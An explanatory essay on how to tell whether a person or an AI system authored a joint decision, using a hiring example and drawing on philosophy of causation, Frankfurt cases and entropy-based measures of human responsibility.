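# Tests of whether a human or an AI system authored a joint decision

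## What it means to author a decision made with an AI system

A joint decision is one to which a person and an AI system both contribute information, options, judgment or action. A decision's author is the party whose judgment settled what was decided. A person deciding alone normally weighs the options, picks one, acts on it and takes the blame, so the idea of an author is hardly needed. When an AI system supplies the options, ranks them or writes the reasons, those roles can fall to different parties, and it becomes unclear whether the person who signed off decided anything.

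### The hiring case

A company has one post to fill. Its hiring manager writes the advertisement and lists the requirements, and 200 people apply. An AI system reads the applications and gives the manager a ranked list of five candidates, with a written reason for each. The manager appoints the top candidate.

Cases like this are common. More than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). A person is usually involved too. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2024 figure that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review. Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, work much as the manager does. Since 2023 they have seen a list of recommended candidates before starting their own search, as *Human, Algorithm,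 or Both?* (2026) describes. However, they can skip the list or keep searching after seeing it, while the manager in the hiring case does neither.

### The steps of a decision

Engineers who study automation have long divided tasks into functions that a person or a machine could perform. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) listed four: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reported an experiment that used monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Neither list includes the step of deciding, in hiring for example, that there is a post to fill and what a good candidate would look like. Merging the two lists and adding that step gives six functions.

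| Step | What the AI system did | What the manager did |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Nothing | Wrote the advertisement and the requirements |
| Gathering information | Read 200 applications | Read five names and five reasons |
| Producing options | Cut 200 candidates to five | Nothing |
| Evaluating | Ranked the five and wrote the reasons | Read the reasons, with unknown care |
| Choosing | Put one candidate first | Appointed that candidate |
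| Carrying out | Nothing | Made the offer |

The manager handles the beginning and end of the process, and the AI system handles most of the middle. By a crude count, the AI system turned down 195 people and the manager turned down four. That count overstates the system's part if 190 of the applicants had no realistic chance, and understates it if the manager seriously considered only the first name on the shortlist.

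The evaluating step is the hardest to attribute. A language model can rank a shortlist against a rubric for the role and give reasons for the order, but *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, warns that someone has to check such reasons against the source evidence, because a plausible explanation may still be wrong. The manager has five plausible explanations. Who authored this step depends a good deal on whether the manager opened any of the applications, which the case doesn't say.

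In *What Makes Creation Human?*, Cao (2026) argues that authorship of creative work depends on whether the person's judgment and reasons shaped the result. Adding up who did more of the steps doesn't settle it, and neither does the amount of manual effort, the degree of automation, the origin of the idea or the final selection. A person who enters dozens of prompts and picks the best output may only be reacting to what the system offers. It is also possible to leave nearly all the execution to the system and still set the theme, standards and direction.

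The argument applies reasonably well to hiring. A manager who thought hard about the requirements and used the AI system to apply them may have authored more of the appointment than one who asked for "someone good" and then studied the list closely. The comparison is imperfect because a picture or a novel goes through many rounds of revision, in which the creator's reasons can change, and the hiring case has one round.

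### Causing, answering for, controlling and feeling

Four other relations between a person and a decision are easy to confuse with authorship, because they usually go along with it.

Causing the outcome is the broadest of them. Suppose a clerk misplaces the application of the person who would have come first, before the AI system reads the pile. The clerk has changed who gets the job, but did not weigh the applications or choose anyone, and so is a cause of the appointment but not its author.

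People's everyday judgments of causality seem to depend on more than causation alone. In one study from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read stories in which one party told another to make money, and the second independently decided to do so by hacking banks. Participants assigned more causality and more blame to whichever party did the hacking, human or AI. The hacker both chose the method and carried it out, so it is unclear which of these the participants were responding to.

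A person can also be responsible for a decision without having done much to author it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, separate role responsibility (the duties that go with a job) from causal responsibility (what the person actually contributed to the outcome), and both from legal and moral responsibility. They point out that the law may hold a person fully responsible for a bad outcome they contributed very little to. If the appointed candidate turns out to have forged a degree certificate, the company may well discipline the manager without finding out whose judgment put the candidate first, because appointments are the manager's job.

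Another reason not to infer authorship from blame is an asymmetry that Porsdam Mann and colleagues described in 2023 and that Cao discusses: people who use generative AI tend to get full blame for harmful output but struggle to claim full credit for good output. If the person's contribution is the same in both cases, as it could be, at least one of these judgments is a poor guide to what the person did.

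Control is the power to affect the outcome, and people can have it without using it. A managing director who can cancel any appointment in the company has control over each one, even if they have never heard of the candidate. Douer and Meyer treat control as a necessary condition for assigning responsibility, but add that someone with full authority to override a system may still have only a minor effect on what happens.

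The kind of control also matters. Cao borrows a distinction from a survey by Nguyen and colleagues between causal control, which is the technical ability to intervene, and normative control, which requires that the intervention be informed, justified and made by someone competent. A manager with a "reject" button has causal control regardless of what they know. Normative control is much closer to authorship, but harder to establish, because it depends on what the manager understood about the candidates and the ranking.

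Finally, there is felt ownership, the sense that a decision was one's own. This feeling can be wrong. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes an experiment by Wegner and colleagues in which a participant in a smock stood with arms at their sides while an experimenter behind them reached forward through the sleeves. Many participants felt that they were controlling the experimenter's arms, and the feeling was strongest when a voice told them beforehand what the hands would do next. The manager is in a slightly similar position, having read the case for the first candidate just before choosing that candidate. The arm experiment can't show whether a preview of reasons creates an illusion of deciding, as a preview of movements created an illusion of moving.

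People's immediate feeling of agency can also differ from their judgment on reflection. Didion and colleagues ran two experiments in which people gave an instruction and a computer acted on it. They measured the immediate feeling indirectly, through a known effect in which people perceive the time between a voluntary action and its result as shorter than it was. Participants showed this feeling for the computer's first action but not for the final outcome. When asked to reflect, however, they judged that they had caused the final outcome, provided it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific.

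Most research of this kind concerns movements and their effects, which are quite different from hiring decisions. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, distinguishes the experiences of deciding, moving and causing an effect, and finds that researchers have almost never measured the experience of deciding. The manager's case concerns that experience, and Kong expects generative AI to have its influence there, while an intention is still forming.

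Questionnaires measure authorship more directly, but they have their own problems. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* reports an experiment in which 300 participants each read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. As AI involvement rose, average ratings on a seven-point scale fell from 5.66 to 4.70 to 3.88 for psychological ownership and from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87 for human responsibility. The scenarios described how much authority the human had, so the ratings partly repeat what participants had just read, as the paper acknowledges. The parallel declines therefore do not establish that ownership and responsibility move together.

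In other settings, people may claim authorship of AI-generated text without feeling that the text is theirs, according to research summarised in *Vibe Interventions* (2026). That research also found that giving people more influence over the text increased their sense of ownership, while merely personalising it did not. An informal survey, *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), found that people felt more ownership when they understood the output, and also when the AI system had helped them achieve something beyond their own abilities. The last finding is a problem for using a feeling of ownership to test authorship, because a manager might feel proudest of an appointment they could not have made alone.

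### Why anyone asks

People want to know who authored a decision for at least three reasons, and these call for different evidence.

One reason to ask who authored a decision is to assign blame or credit. The question is then usually about a single past decision and what the person could reasonably have done about it. If the first candidate's application contained an obvious falsehood, it matters whether the manager had access to the application and time to check it.

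Another is to find out which legal rules apply. Workday, a company that sells hiring software, faces a proposed class action alleging that its tools screened out applicants unlawfully. Workday says the tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else". In June 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, nevertheless let most of the contested claims proceed, as Claims Journal reported. Lin applied California law because Workday had allegedly participated in unlawful conduct from its headquarters there. Participation requires less than authorship, so a court may be able to settle liability without deciding who authored a rejection.

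The same facts can raise different questions in different branches of law. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) considers a report that draws on an AI system's research. The report reflects the user's inputs and the system's own choices about sources, weighting and structure, and nobody can reliably trace which parts came from the user and which from the system. The question in copyright law is who the author is, in patent law who the inventor is, and in tort law who should pay for the harm.

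The remaining reason is to know whether people still direct their own affairs. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, define autonomy as the ability to decide and act on values that are significantly one's own. They divide it into competence, meaning the capacity for informed judgment in some domain, and authenticity, meaning that the values at work are the person's own. They don't regard every loss as bad. A programmer who can no longer write code alone may have lost little that matters if the programmer and assistant together do better than the programmer once did alone. They worry much more about people losing the ability to make their own judgments, or control over their own values.

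A test that suits one of these purposes may be poor for another. The power to refuse a candidate is highly relevant to blame, since a manager who could have stopped a bad appointment has less of an excuse. But it is weak evidence of self-direction if the manager has approved every first-ranked candidate for three years. The ability to find good candidates without the AI system is strong evidence that the manager's competence has survived, but it has very little bearing on whether the manager should have noticed a forged certificate.

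### What a test can establish

A test of authorship can take one of three forms. It can set a necessary condition, in which case anyone who fails is not the author, but anyone who passes might be. It can set a sufficient condition, which is enough to show that a person is the author. For example, few people would dispute that the manager made the decision if the manager had thrown away the list, read all 200 applications and appointed someone the system had ranked 140th, for reasons the manager could defend. A manager who did none of this might still be the author. The third form of test measures the degree to which the manager is the author.

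Writers on the subject tend not to claim that their conditions are sufficient for authorship. Cao treats the requirement that a person's reasons shape the work as important but not enough by itself to establish authorship. Douer and Meyer assume that people have meaningful control only if they are causally responsible for at least part of the outcome, and they then measure how large that part is.

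Tests also differ in whether they apply to one decision or a long run of them. Douer and Meyer distinguish retrospective causal responsibility, which concerns a known set of actions and their outcome, from prospective causal responsibility, which is a person's average contribution across the situations that might arise. The two can differ greatly. For example, a manager who follows the AI system's ranking 95 times in 100 looks passive over the year, but may still clearly be the author of the other five appointments.

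Wilson and colleagues gave 528 people a job description, five résumés and, in most rounds, simulated AI recommendations, and asked them to pick three candidates to interview. The researchers had chosen work histories of closely similar quality. Without recommendations, or with racially neutral ones, participants selected white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Any one of those choices would have looked reasonable, because the candidates were about equally good. The researchers could see the AI system's influence only by comparing selection rates across 1,526 rounds.

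There are four main candidates for a test of human authorship, and each puts a different question to the hiring manager:

- Dependence on the person: would someone else have got the job if the manager had taken no part (the removal test), or if the manager's input had been different (the variation test)?
- Veto: could the manager have stopped the appointment, whether or not the manager ever used that power?
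- Understanding of the rationale: did the manager grasp the considerations that favoured the first candidate over the other candidates?
- Unaided alternatives: could the manager have come up with candidates worth appointing without the AI system's suggestions?

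## Whether the outcome depended on the human

An event depends counterfactually on an earlier one if it would not have happened without the earlier one. If a manager had never advertised a job, nobody would have got it, so the appointment depends counterfactually on the advertisement. Lawyers call this the but-for test. The philosopher David Lewis based a theory of causation on it in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains his theory and the problems other philosophers have since found in it.

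### Removing the person or changing their input

There are two tests of whether the outcome of a joint decision depended on the person. The removal test compares the actual outcome with what would have happened if the person had taken no part. The variation test compares it with what would have happened if the person had given a different input, such as a preference for another candidate.

The removal test requires an assumption about what would have happened without the person, which the hiring case doesn't specify. The result therefore depends more on the company's cover arrangements than on who decided. If the company would have left the post empty, the appointment depended on the manager, but it would have depended just as much on a manager who clicked "appoint" without reading anything. If a deputy would have appointed the top name on the list, the appointment did not depend on the manager,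 even if the manager had spent a week on it.

The variation test requires choosing which input to change. If that input is the final click, almost any manager passes, because clicking on another name would have given someone else the job. If it is the manager's own opinion of the candidates, a manager who always takes the top name fails, because that opinion has no effect on the click.

When the test supposes a manager who preferred someone else, the AI system's list should stay the same and only the manager's view of it should change. Otherwise the test would not separate a change in the manager from a change in the list. This follows Lewis's approach, in which the past stays as it was until about the moment of the change. Lewis excluded from his theory what he called backtracking, which here would mean reasoning that if the manager had preferred someone else, it would have been because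 the AI system had ranked someone else first.

The same test works on the AI system. When Wilson and colleagues changed which group the simulated recommendations favoured, participants' choices of whom to interview shifted the same way. This is good evidence that the choices depended on the recommendations, but it doesn't show how much they also depended on the participants' own judgment.

The removal and variation tests can give different results. Suppose the company has a standing rule that on Friday it appoints whoever the AI system ranks first, unless the manager has already appointed someone. The manager knows the work of one applicant, Hanna, decides on her before the list arrives, and appoints her on Wednesday. The AI system has also ranked her first.

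If the manager had taken no part, Hanna would have got the job on Friday, so the manager fails the removal test. But if the manager had chosen someone else, that person would have got the job, so the manager passes the variation test. The AI system fails both tests, because the manager would have appointed Hanna without its ranking or with a different one. The variation test gives the better answer here, since the manager chose Hanna regardless of the ranking.

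### When two contributions are each enough

The removal test fails in Hanna's case because two things were each enough to get her the job. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) calls an effect overdetermined if it has more than one sufficient cause, and gives the example of a firing squad. Alice's bullet passes through Ben's heart at the same moment that Cynthia's passes through his brain. Ben would still have died if only one of them had shot him, so the removal test would imply that neither killed him.

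Overdetermination may be quite common in joint decisions, though Lewis thought it fairly rare in general. A company buys a screening system hoping it will pick the people a good manager would pick, and the better the system and the manager are, the more often they will agree. If each could act without the other, removing the manager would not change the outcome when they agree. A careful manager working with an accurate system would therefore fail the removal test more often than a careless manager would.

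Philosophers distinguish symmetrical overdetermination, where nothing favours one contribution over the other, as with Alice and Cynthia, from pre-emption, where one contribution causes the outcome and the other is only a backup. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) sets the symmetrical cases aside because people have no clear opinion about them, and concentrates on pre-emption, where they do.

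One of Lewis's examples is close to the manager's position. A sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. Either order alone would have been enough. But the soldiers know that they must obey the superior officer if orders conflict, so Lewis concludes that they advanced because the major told them to. If the major had given a different order, the soldiers would have acted differently, whereas a different order from the sergeant would not have changed what they did. A manager whose choice prevails over the AI system's ranking is like the major, provided that the manager has actually made a choice.

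Refusals can also overdetermine an outcome. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, discuss US states in which a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse, each can point out that the prisoner would have been executed anyway. Jiang and Naumov call this a responsibility gap, because they hold a party responsible only if it had an action certain to prevent the outcome. The gap remains if the board decides first, since the board can't guarantee clemency and the governor can't overrule the board's refusal. The same gap arises when an AI system and a recruiter both reject an applicant and either rejection is final.

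### Frankfurt's standby intervener

Jiang and Naumov credit their principle to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, but Frankfurt stated it in order to reject it in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). The principle of alternate possibilities holds that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt argued that someone may be fully responsible for an action they could not have avoided.

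Frankfurt began with a man, Jones, who decides to do something for his own reasons and then receives a terrible threat ordering him to do exactly that. He imagined three versions of Jones. The first ignores the threat because he never changes his mind. The second panics, forgets his decision, and acts out of fear. The third would have given in to the threat, but he acts on his original decision instead. Frankfurt held the first and third responsible but not the second, although all three did the same thing.

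A manager who has settled on Hanna and then sees her at the top of the list may ignore the ranking, may drop their own judgment and defer to it, or may be someone who would have deferred but in fact acted on reasons they already had. Hanna gets the job in all three cases. Frankfurt conceded that it would be very difficult for anyone to know which of these had happened to Jones, and the same is true of the manager.

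A defender of the principle can reply that Jones could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but would prefer not to reveal himself. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide. (Perhaps Jones's face always twitches before he decides one way and never before he decides the other.)
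2. If Jones is about to decide against Black's wishes, Black will make him decide and act as Black wants, by hypnosis, a potion or direct manipulation of his brain.
3. So Jones cannot do otherwise.
4. Jones decides, for reasons of his own, to do what Black wants. Black does nothing.
5. Black's readiness to step in played no part in what Jones did, and a fact that played no part in an action gives no reason to excuse it.
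6. So Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black, although he could not have done otherwise.

Frankfurt added that a machine could take Black's place. Fischer (2012) describes such cases as a special kind of pre-emptive overdetermination, with Black as the unused backup. Black also defeats the variation test if the input being changed is Jones's inclination. If Jones had been inclined to do something else, Black would have stepped in and the action would have been the same.

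The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) reviews philosophers' objections to several parts of the argument. Some deny step 3, arguing that Jones keeps a general ability to do otherwise, much as someone stranded miles from any car still knows how to drive. Jones does seem to keep that ability, but it is probably weaker than the one the principle's defenders had in mind.

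Others argue that Black leaves open a small alternative, since Jones could have failed to do the thing *on his own*. Fischer calls such alternatives flickers of freedom and thinks they are too slight to matter, because in the alternative Jones does nothing and Black uses him as a puppet. Some defenders of the principle reply that the flicker need not be an action, and that its existence is enough to show that nothing had determined what Jones did.

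A dilemma about step 1 has been more influential. If the twitch determines what Jones will decide, an earlier cause has fixed his decision, and philosophers who think this rules out responsibility will not grant that he is responsible. If the twitch does not determine his decision, Jones could still have decided otherwise after it, and step 3 fails.

Derk Pereboom answered with the case of Joe, who is considering an illegal tax deduction. Joe could change his mind only if a strong moral reason occurred to him, which could happen at any moment but isn't determined by anything. A hidden device would force him to cheat if such a reason did occur, but none does, and he cheats on his own. No earlier sign determines his decision, yet he could not have decided otherwise. David Hunt's answer removed the sign by supposing that something has blocked every neural pathway except the one Jones uses. Critics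 doubt that this differs much from determining the choice. Philosophers disagree about whether any of these cases succeeds.

A workplace version does not need predictions. Suppose that the company's software lets the manager submit any name but replaces it with the AI system's first choice if the two differ. This avoids the dilemma because the software acts only after the manager has chosen. However, the manager could still have *decided* otherwise, though to no effect. The same is true of the man in John Locke's story who happily stays in a room without knowing that it is locked. He could not have left, but he could have decided to try.

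In this version, who gets the job does not depend on the manager under either test. The system's first choice gets the job whether the manager is absent or chooses someone else. Yet if the manager read the applications and chose Hanna on her merits, and the software did not replace that choice, it would be strange to say that the software made the decision. For a single appointment, then, a person can be the author even when the outcome does not depend on them.

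However, the case for authorship is weaker here than the case for moral responsibility. Frankfurt himself wrote of Jones, "What action he performs is not up to him." That matters little for whether to blame Jones, but more for whose judgment settled the decision, because "settled" is ambiguous. The manager's judgment produced the appointment, while the system's ranking would have prevailed in any disagreement. A manager who agreed with the software all year could fairly claim to have authored each choice, but not to have controlled whom the company hired.

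A person can also be responsible for a decision they did not author. Frankfurt proposed that a person is not responsible if they acted *only* because they could not have done otherwise. Someone who appoints the top name because reading applications is tedious does not have that excuse. They could have read the applications, and they may well be to blame for a bad appointment, but they did not use their own judgment to pick the candidate.

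### Holding some facts fixed

Computer scientists have tried to repair the dependence test so that it can cope with backups. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. The simplified version works like this. List the relevant facts and how each depends on the others. Hold some of those facts as they actually were. Then change the suspected cause. If there is any set of facts that you can hold fixed so that the change alters the outcome, the suspect is a cause. (A further condition removes idle extras, so that dropping a cigarette can cause a fire but dropping a cigarette and sneezing does not count as the cause.)

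Hanna's case has three relevant facts besides the outcome: the manager appointed her on Wednesday, the AI system ranked her first, and the automatic appointment on Friday did not happen. If we hold the last fact fixed and suppose that the manager never acted, nobody gets the job, so the manager's appointment was a cause. The ranking was not a cause, because if the system had ranked someone else first, Hanna would still have the job from Wednesday, whichever other facts we hold fixed. The repair therefore gives the answer that the removal test missed.

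The definitions disagree about symmetrical cases. Suppose that a candidate gets an interview if either the manager or the AI system approves, and both do. Neither approval is a backup that failed to operate, so there is no such fact to hold fixed. The earlier definitions count each approval as a cause because they let us suppose that the other party had withheld approval. Halpern's 2015 version lets us hold fixed only what actually happened, so it counts the two approvals together as the cause and each one as *part* of a cause.

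The answer can change if the list of facts changes. Suppose the list also records whether the approval came from the manager alone, the system alone, or both. Then each approval becomes a cause in its own right, because without it the interview would have come about differently. Halpern considers this a merit of the definition, since anyone who lists the route to approval presumably cares about it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, says that there is not necessarily a right model, and that arguments about causes should become arguments about which model describes the world better. For joint decisions, people have to decide whether "interviewed after a human approved" and "interviewed on the system's approval alone" are the same outcome, because the mathematics does not determine this.

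A more serious objection concerns switches. Suppose the company has two screening systems, both of which would have ranked Hanna first, and the manager picks one. Most people would say that this choice made no difference to whether she got the job. But if we hold fixed the fact that the other system sent no list, then had the manager picked that system, no list would have arrived and nobody would have got the job. The choice of system therefore counts as a cause of Hanna's appointment.

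Halpern discusses the same problem with a train that arrives whichever of two tracks it takes. He replies that we should disregard scenarios less normal than what actually happened, such as a train failing to take the track to which the switch directs it. But the repair relied on a similarly odd scenario in Hanna's case, where the manager did nothing and the automatic appointment still failed to happen. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that this problem is one of principle, because the strategy that lets counterfactual theories handle overdetermination and pre-emption also leads to wrong results about switches.

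### Degrees of responsibility

Being a cause is all or nothing. In an election that ends 11 to 0, every voter is a cause of the victory under the 2001 definition, just as every voter on the winning side is when the vote is 6 to 5. To capture the difference, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, defined a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1/(N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the contribution pivotal, meaning that the outcome would then depend on it. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

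After an 11 to 0 vote, changing one person's vote would not change the winner. If five of the others had voted the other way, the count would have been 6 to 5, and changing that person's vote would then have changed the winner. So N is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. When the manager and the AI system both approve an interview and either approval is sufficient, the interview would have depended on the manager if the system alone had withheld approval. That is one change, so N is 1 and the manager's degree is 1/2, as is the system's.

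| Rule and votes | Other changes needed (N) | Degree for each contributor to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, 6 to 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority rule, 11 to 0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| Both the manager and the AI system must approve, and both do | 0 | 1 |
| Either may approve, and both do | 1 | 1/2 |
| Any one of a manager and three AI systems may approve, and all four do | 3 | 1/4 |

The degrees don't have to add up to 1, so a degree of 1/2 doesn't mean that the manager made half of the decision. When both approvals are necessary, the manager and the system each have a degree of 1, and the eleven voters' degrees add up to almost 2.

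The degree also doesn't depend on what the manager was thinking. In the last three rows of the table, it falls from 1 to 1/4 because of how the company arranged the approvals, even if the manager read the application with equal care each time. A manager who tossed a coin would get the same numbers. Chockler and Halpern say that their measure leaves out intentions and the alternative actions a person had, and that it is therefore not a measure of moral responsibility; for much the same reason, it doesn't measure authorship either.

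Chockler and Halpern account for the person's beliefs with a separate measure, the degree of blame. This is the average degree of responsibility across the situations that the person considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely the person thought each one was. Suppose the manager thinks it equally likely that either approval is enough or that both are necessary. If both parties approve, the manager's degree of blame for the interview is the average of 1/2 and 1, or 3/4. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may care more about what the person should have believed. A doctor who did not know that a drug was dangerous for a patient with high blood pressure has no blame based on the doctor's own beliefs, but a good deal based on what a competent doctor would have believed.

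Douer and Meyer point out that the formula has limits as a measure for human-AI teams. It treats the world as deterministic and applies in retrospect to one known set of actions. It also suits parties who can fully replace one another or who are each indispensable, whereas people and machines mostly do interdependent work, as when one party uses the other's information to make a choice. Douer and Meyer instead use entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to estimate the person's average contribution over many cases.

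### Whether the outcome followed the person's reasons

A manager who chooses between two job candidates by tossing a coin passes the variation test for the final click, because the opposite toss would have given the other candidate the job. But the outcome isn't connected to any reason for preferring one candidate to the other. A more demanding test would change the reasons for preferring a candidate and check whether the outcome changes accordingly.

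John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed an account of this kind in 1998, partly in response to Frankfurt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they distinguish regulative control from guidance control. Regulative control requires that the person have alternatives, which Black takes away from Jones. Guidance control requires only that the action come from a mechanism that responds to reasons, such as the person's ordinary deliberation. The test for guidance control is whether the mechanism that actually operated would have produced a different choice if the reasons had been different. Black's device does not affect the result, because it was not part of that mechanism.

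The test could be applied to the manager by keeping the manager's way of choosing fixed and supposing that Hanna's application had shown that she lacked an essential qualification. A manager who reads applications would have chosen someone else, but one who always takes the top name would have appointed her anyway, unless the AI system had detected the problem. One such scenario would probably not be enough to show authorship, because even a very inattentive manager would reject a candidate who had applied for a different job. The test therefore has to consider how wide a range of reasons would have changed the choice.

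It is less clear what counts as the mechanism in a joint decision. If it is the manager's own deliberation, the manager who takes the top name has almost no guidance control. If it is the whole process, including the AI system, it may respond very well to the candidates' merits even though the manager contributes nothing to that. Fischer and Ravizza asked whether Jones was responsible for what his own faculties produced, so their example cannot show whether a ranking that the company bought is part of the manager's faculties.

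In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for humans to have meaningful control over an autonomous system. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The *tracing* condition requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Tracking does not require anyone to act at the moment of decision, and a system might meet both conditions while choosing candidates entirely on its own.

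Applying the tracking condition requires deciding whose reasons count, because a hiring system has several people's reasons to follow. The manager wants someone who will get on with the team, the company wants to fill the post cheaply, and the software vendor wants few complaints from its customers. If the system follows the company's reasons and overrides the manager's, it may still be under human control, but the manager is not the author of its choices. Tracking alone supports the conclusion that some human's reasons shaped the outcome, but naming an author also requires saying which human's.

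A related problem arises when the manager has a bad reason, such as a preference for graduates of their own university. A system that follows this preference is tracking a reason the manager actually has, while one that ignores it may be tracking the reasons the manager *ought* to have. Ignoring the preference is clearly better for safe and fair hiring, but it may be worse for authorship, because a bad decision can be entirely one's own, and a system that quietly corrects the manager's reasons has replaced some of the manager's judgment.

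The manager wrote the requirements weeks ago and may since have learned that the team needs different skills. In that case, a system that keeps to the written requirements follows the manager's earlier reasons, not the current ones. The AI system can also influence the manager's reasons. If the manager prefers Hanna only for the reasons the system wrote beside her name, the appointment does follow the manager's reasons, but changing what the system wrote would have changed those reasons too.

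Tracing is even less specific about authorship. It requires only one suitable person anywhere in the chain, possibly an engineer at the software company who has never heard of Hanna. This requirement is reasonable for ensuring that someone can answer for the outcome, but it does little to show whether the manager decided.

### Dependence on the AI system

In the original hiring case, the appointment depends on the AI system as well as on the manager. Without the system, the manager would have faced 200 applications and might easily have chosen someone else. With a different ranking, the manager would have seen a different top name. The appointment also depends on the advertisement, the candidate's decision to apply, and the clerk's handling of the application. The manager passes a dependence test, but so do many other contributors that are plainly not authors.

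*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) uses a dependence test as the first step in assigning blame between people and AI systems. In its setup, an AI model decides alone when it is confident and refers other cases to a person. When a decision turns out wrong, the framework compares it with what a human-only process would have produced, which is a removal test on the AI model. If people working alone would have avoided the error, the framework assigns responsibility to the model and to whoever designed the rule for referring cases. If people would have made the same error and the model had referred the case, it assigns responsibility to the human reviewer.

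In the remaining scenario, the model never referred the case to people, but they would have made the same error. Qi and colleagues again assign responsibility to the model and the designer, even though a referral would not have changed the outcome. They accept that this may seem counterintuitive, but argue that an AI system should always consider asking for help. They therefore divide responsibility here by a standard of good conduct rather than by the causal facts.

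Without such a standard, there may be no fact about how to divide a single decision between the human and the AI system. The AI system cut 200 applicants to five, and the manager chose one of them. Changing either the shortlist or the manager's pick would have changed who was appointed. Douer and Meyer say that a person's causal responsibility in a highly automated system cannot be separated from the contribution of the system's configuration and reliability.

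## Measuring how much of the outcome came from the human

A single appointment may not divide into a human part and a machine part, but a year of decisions shows a pattern. Suppose someone knows only what the AI system recommended in each case. If they could predict every choice the manager made, the manager added nothing to the recommendations. If the recommendations are no help in predicting the choices, the system added nothing. Douer and Meyer built a formula on this idea. It gives the human share, a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the variation in outcomes is due to the person and not the AI system. (They call it comparative human responsibility.)

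### Entropy and the human share

The formula uses entropy, which measures how uncertain someone is about an outcome before learning it. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Suppose the manager takes applications one at a time and either interviews or rejects each applicant. If the manager interviews half of them, an observer who knows nothing else faces 1 bit of uncertainty about each case. If the manager interviews only one in ten, the observer can guess "reject" and will usually be right, so the uncertainty is 0.47 bits. If the manager rejects everyone, it is 0. The general formula is

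H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where Z is the outcome and p(z) is the proportion of cases that end in outcome z. For the manager who interviews one in ten, this is −(0.1 × log₂ 0.1) − (0.9 × log₂ 0.9), or about 0.33 + 0.14.

Conditional entropy, written H(Z|Y), is the uncertainty about Z that remains once the observer knows Y. Here Y stands for everything on the system's side: the information it gathered, its analysis and its recommendation. Suppose the system recommends interviewing half of the applicants, and the manager follows nine in ten of its recommendations of either kind. The observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. After seeing the recommendation, the observer can predict the manager's choice nine times in ten, and 0.47 bits remain. The human share is the part of the uncertainty that knowing Y does not remove:

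human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

This manager's share is 0.47, although the manager departs from the recommendation in only one case in ten. Entropy rises steeply near certainty, so even a few departures raise the share a lot. A manager who follows 99 recommendations in 100 has a share of 0.08. A manager who always did the opposite of what the system recommended would have a share of 0, because the recommendation would still predict every choice, so the share does not measure how often the manager disagrees with the system.

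To calculate the top line from a table of cases, take the joint entropy of Z and Y, which is the uncertainty about the pair, and subtract the entropy of Y:

H(Z|Y) = H(Z,Y) − H(Y)

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, print a version of the formula that subtracts the entropy of the person's choices instead of H(Y), the entropy of the system's recommendations. This is a slip, since their original paper has the correct form, but copying it can give the wrong human share. Suppose a manager interviews half of the applicants and ignores a system that recommends interviewing one in ten. The joint entropy is 1.47 bits. Subtracting H(Y), which is 0.47 bits, leaves 1 bit and gives the correct human share of 1. Subtracting the entropy of the manager's choices would give a share of 0.47.

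### What the model predicts

Douer and Meyer wanted designers to be able to estimate the human share before building a system, so they used signal detection theory, which describes how well someone can tell two kinds of thing apart when the evidence overlaps. *Sensitivity* is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence for one kind and the average for the other. Someone with a sensitivity of 0 is guessing. With a neutral threshold, someone with a sensitivity of 1 gets 69% of each kind right, and someone with a sensitivity of 2.3 gets 87% right.

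Their main example was a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who makes the final decision. They assumed that the operator knows how good the system is and optimally combines its classification with their own evidence. The human share then depends mostly on the ratio of the system's sensitivity to the operator's. When the system is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the share falls below 20%, and when it is more than three times as sensitive, the share is close to 0. If the two are equally good, the share is around 40–60%. If they are equally poor, it is 60–80%, because a poor system gives the operator little reason to change their mind.

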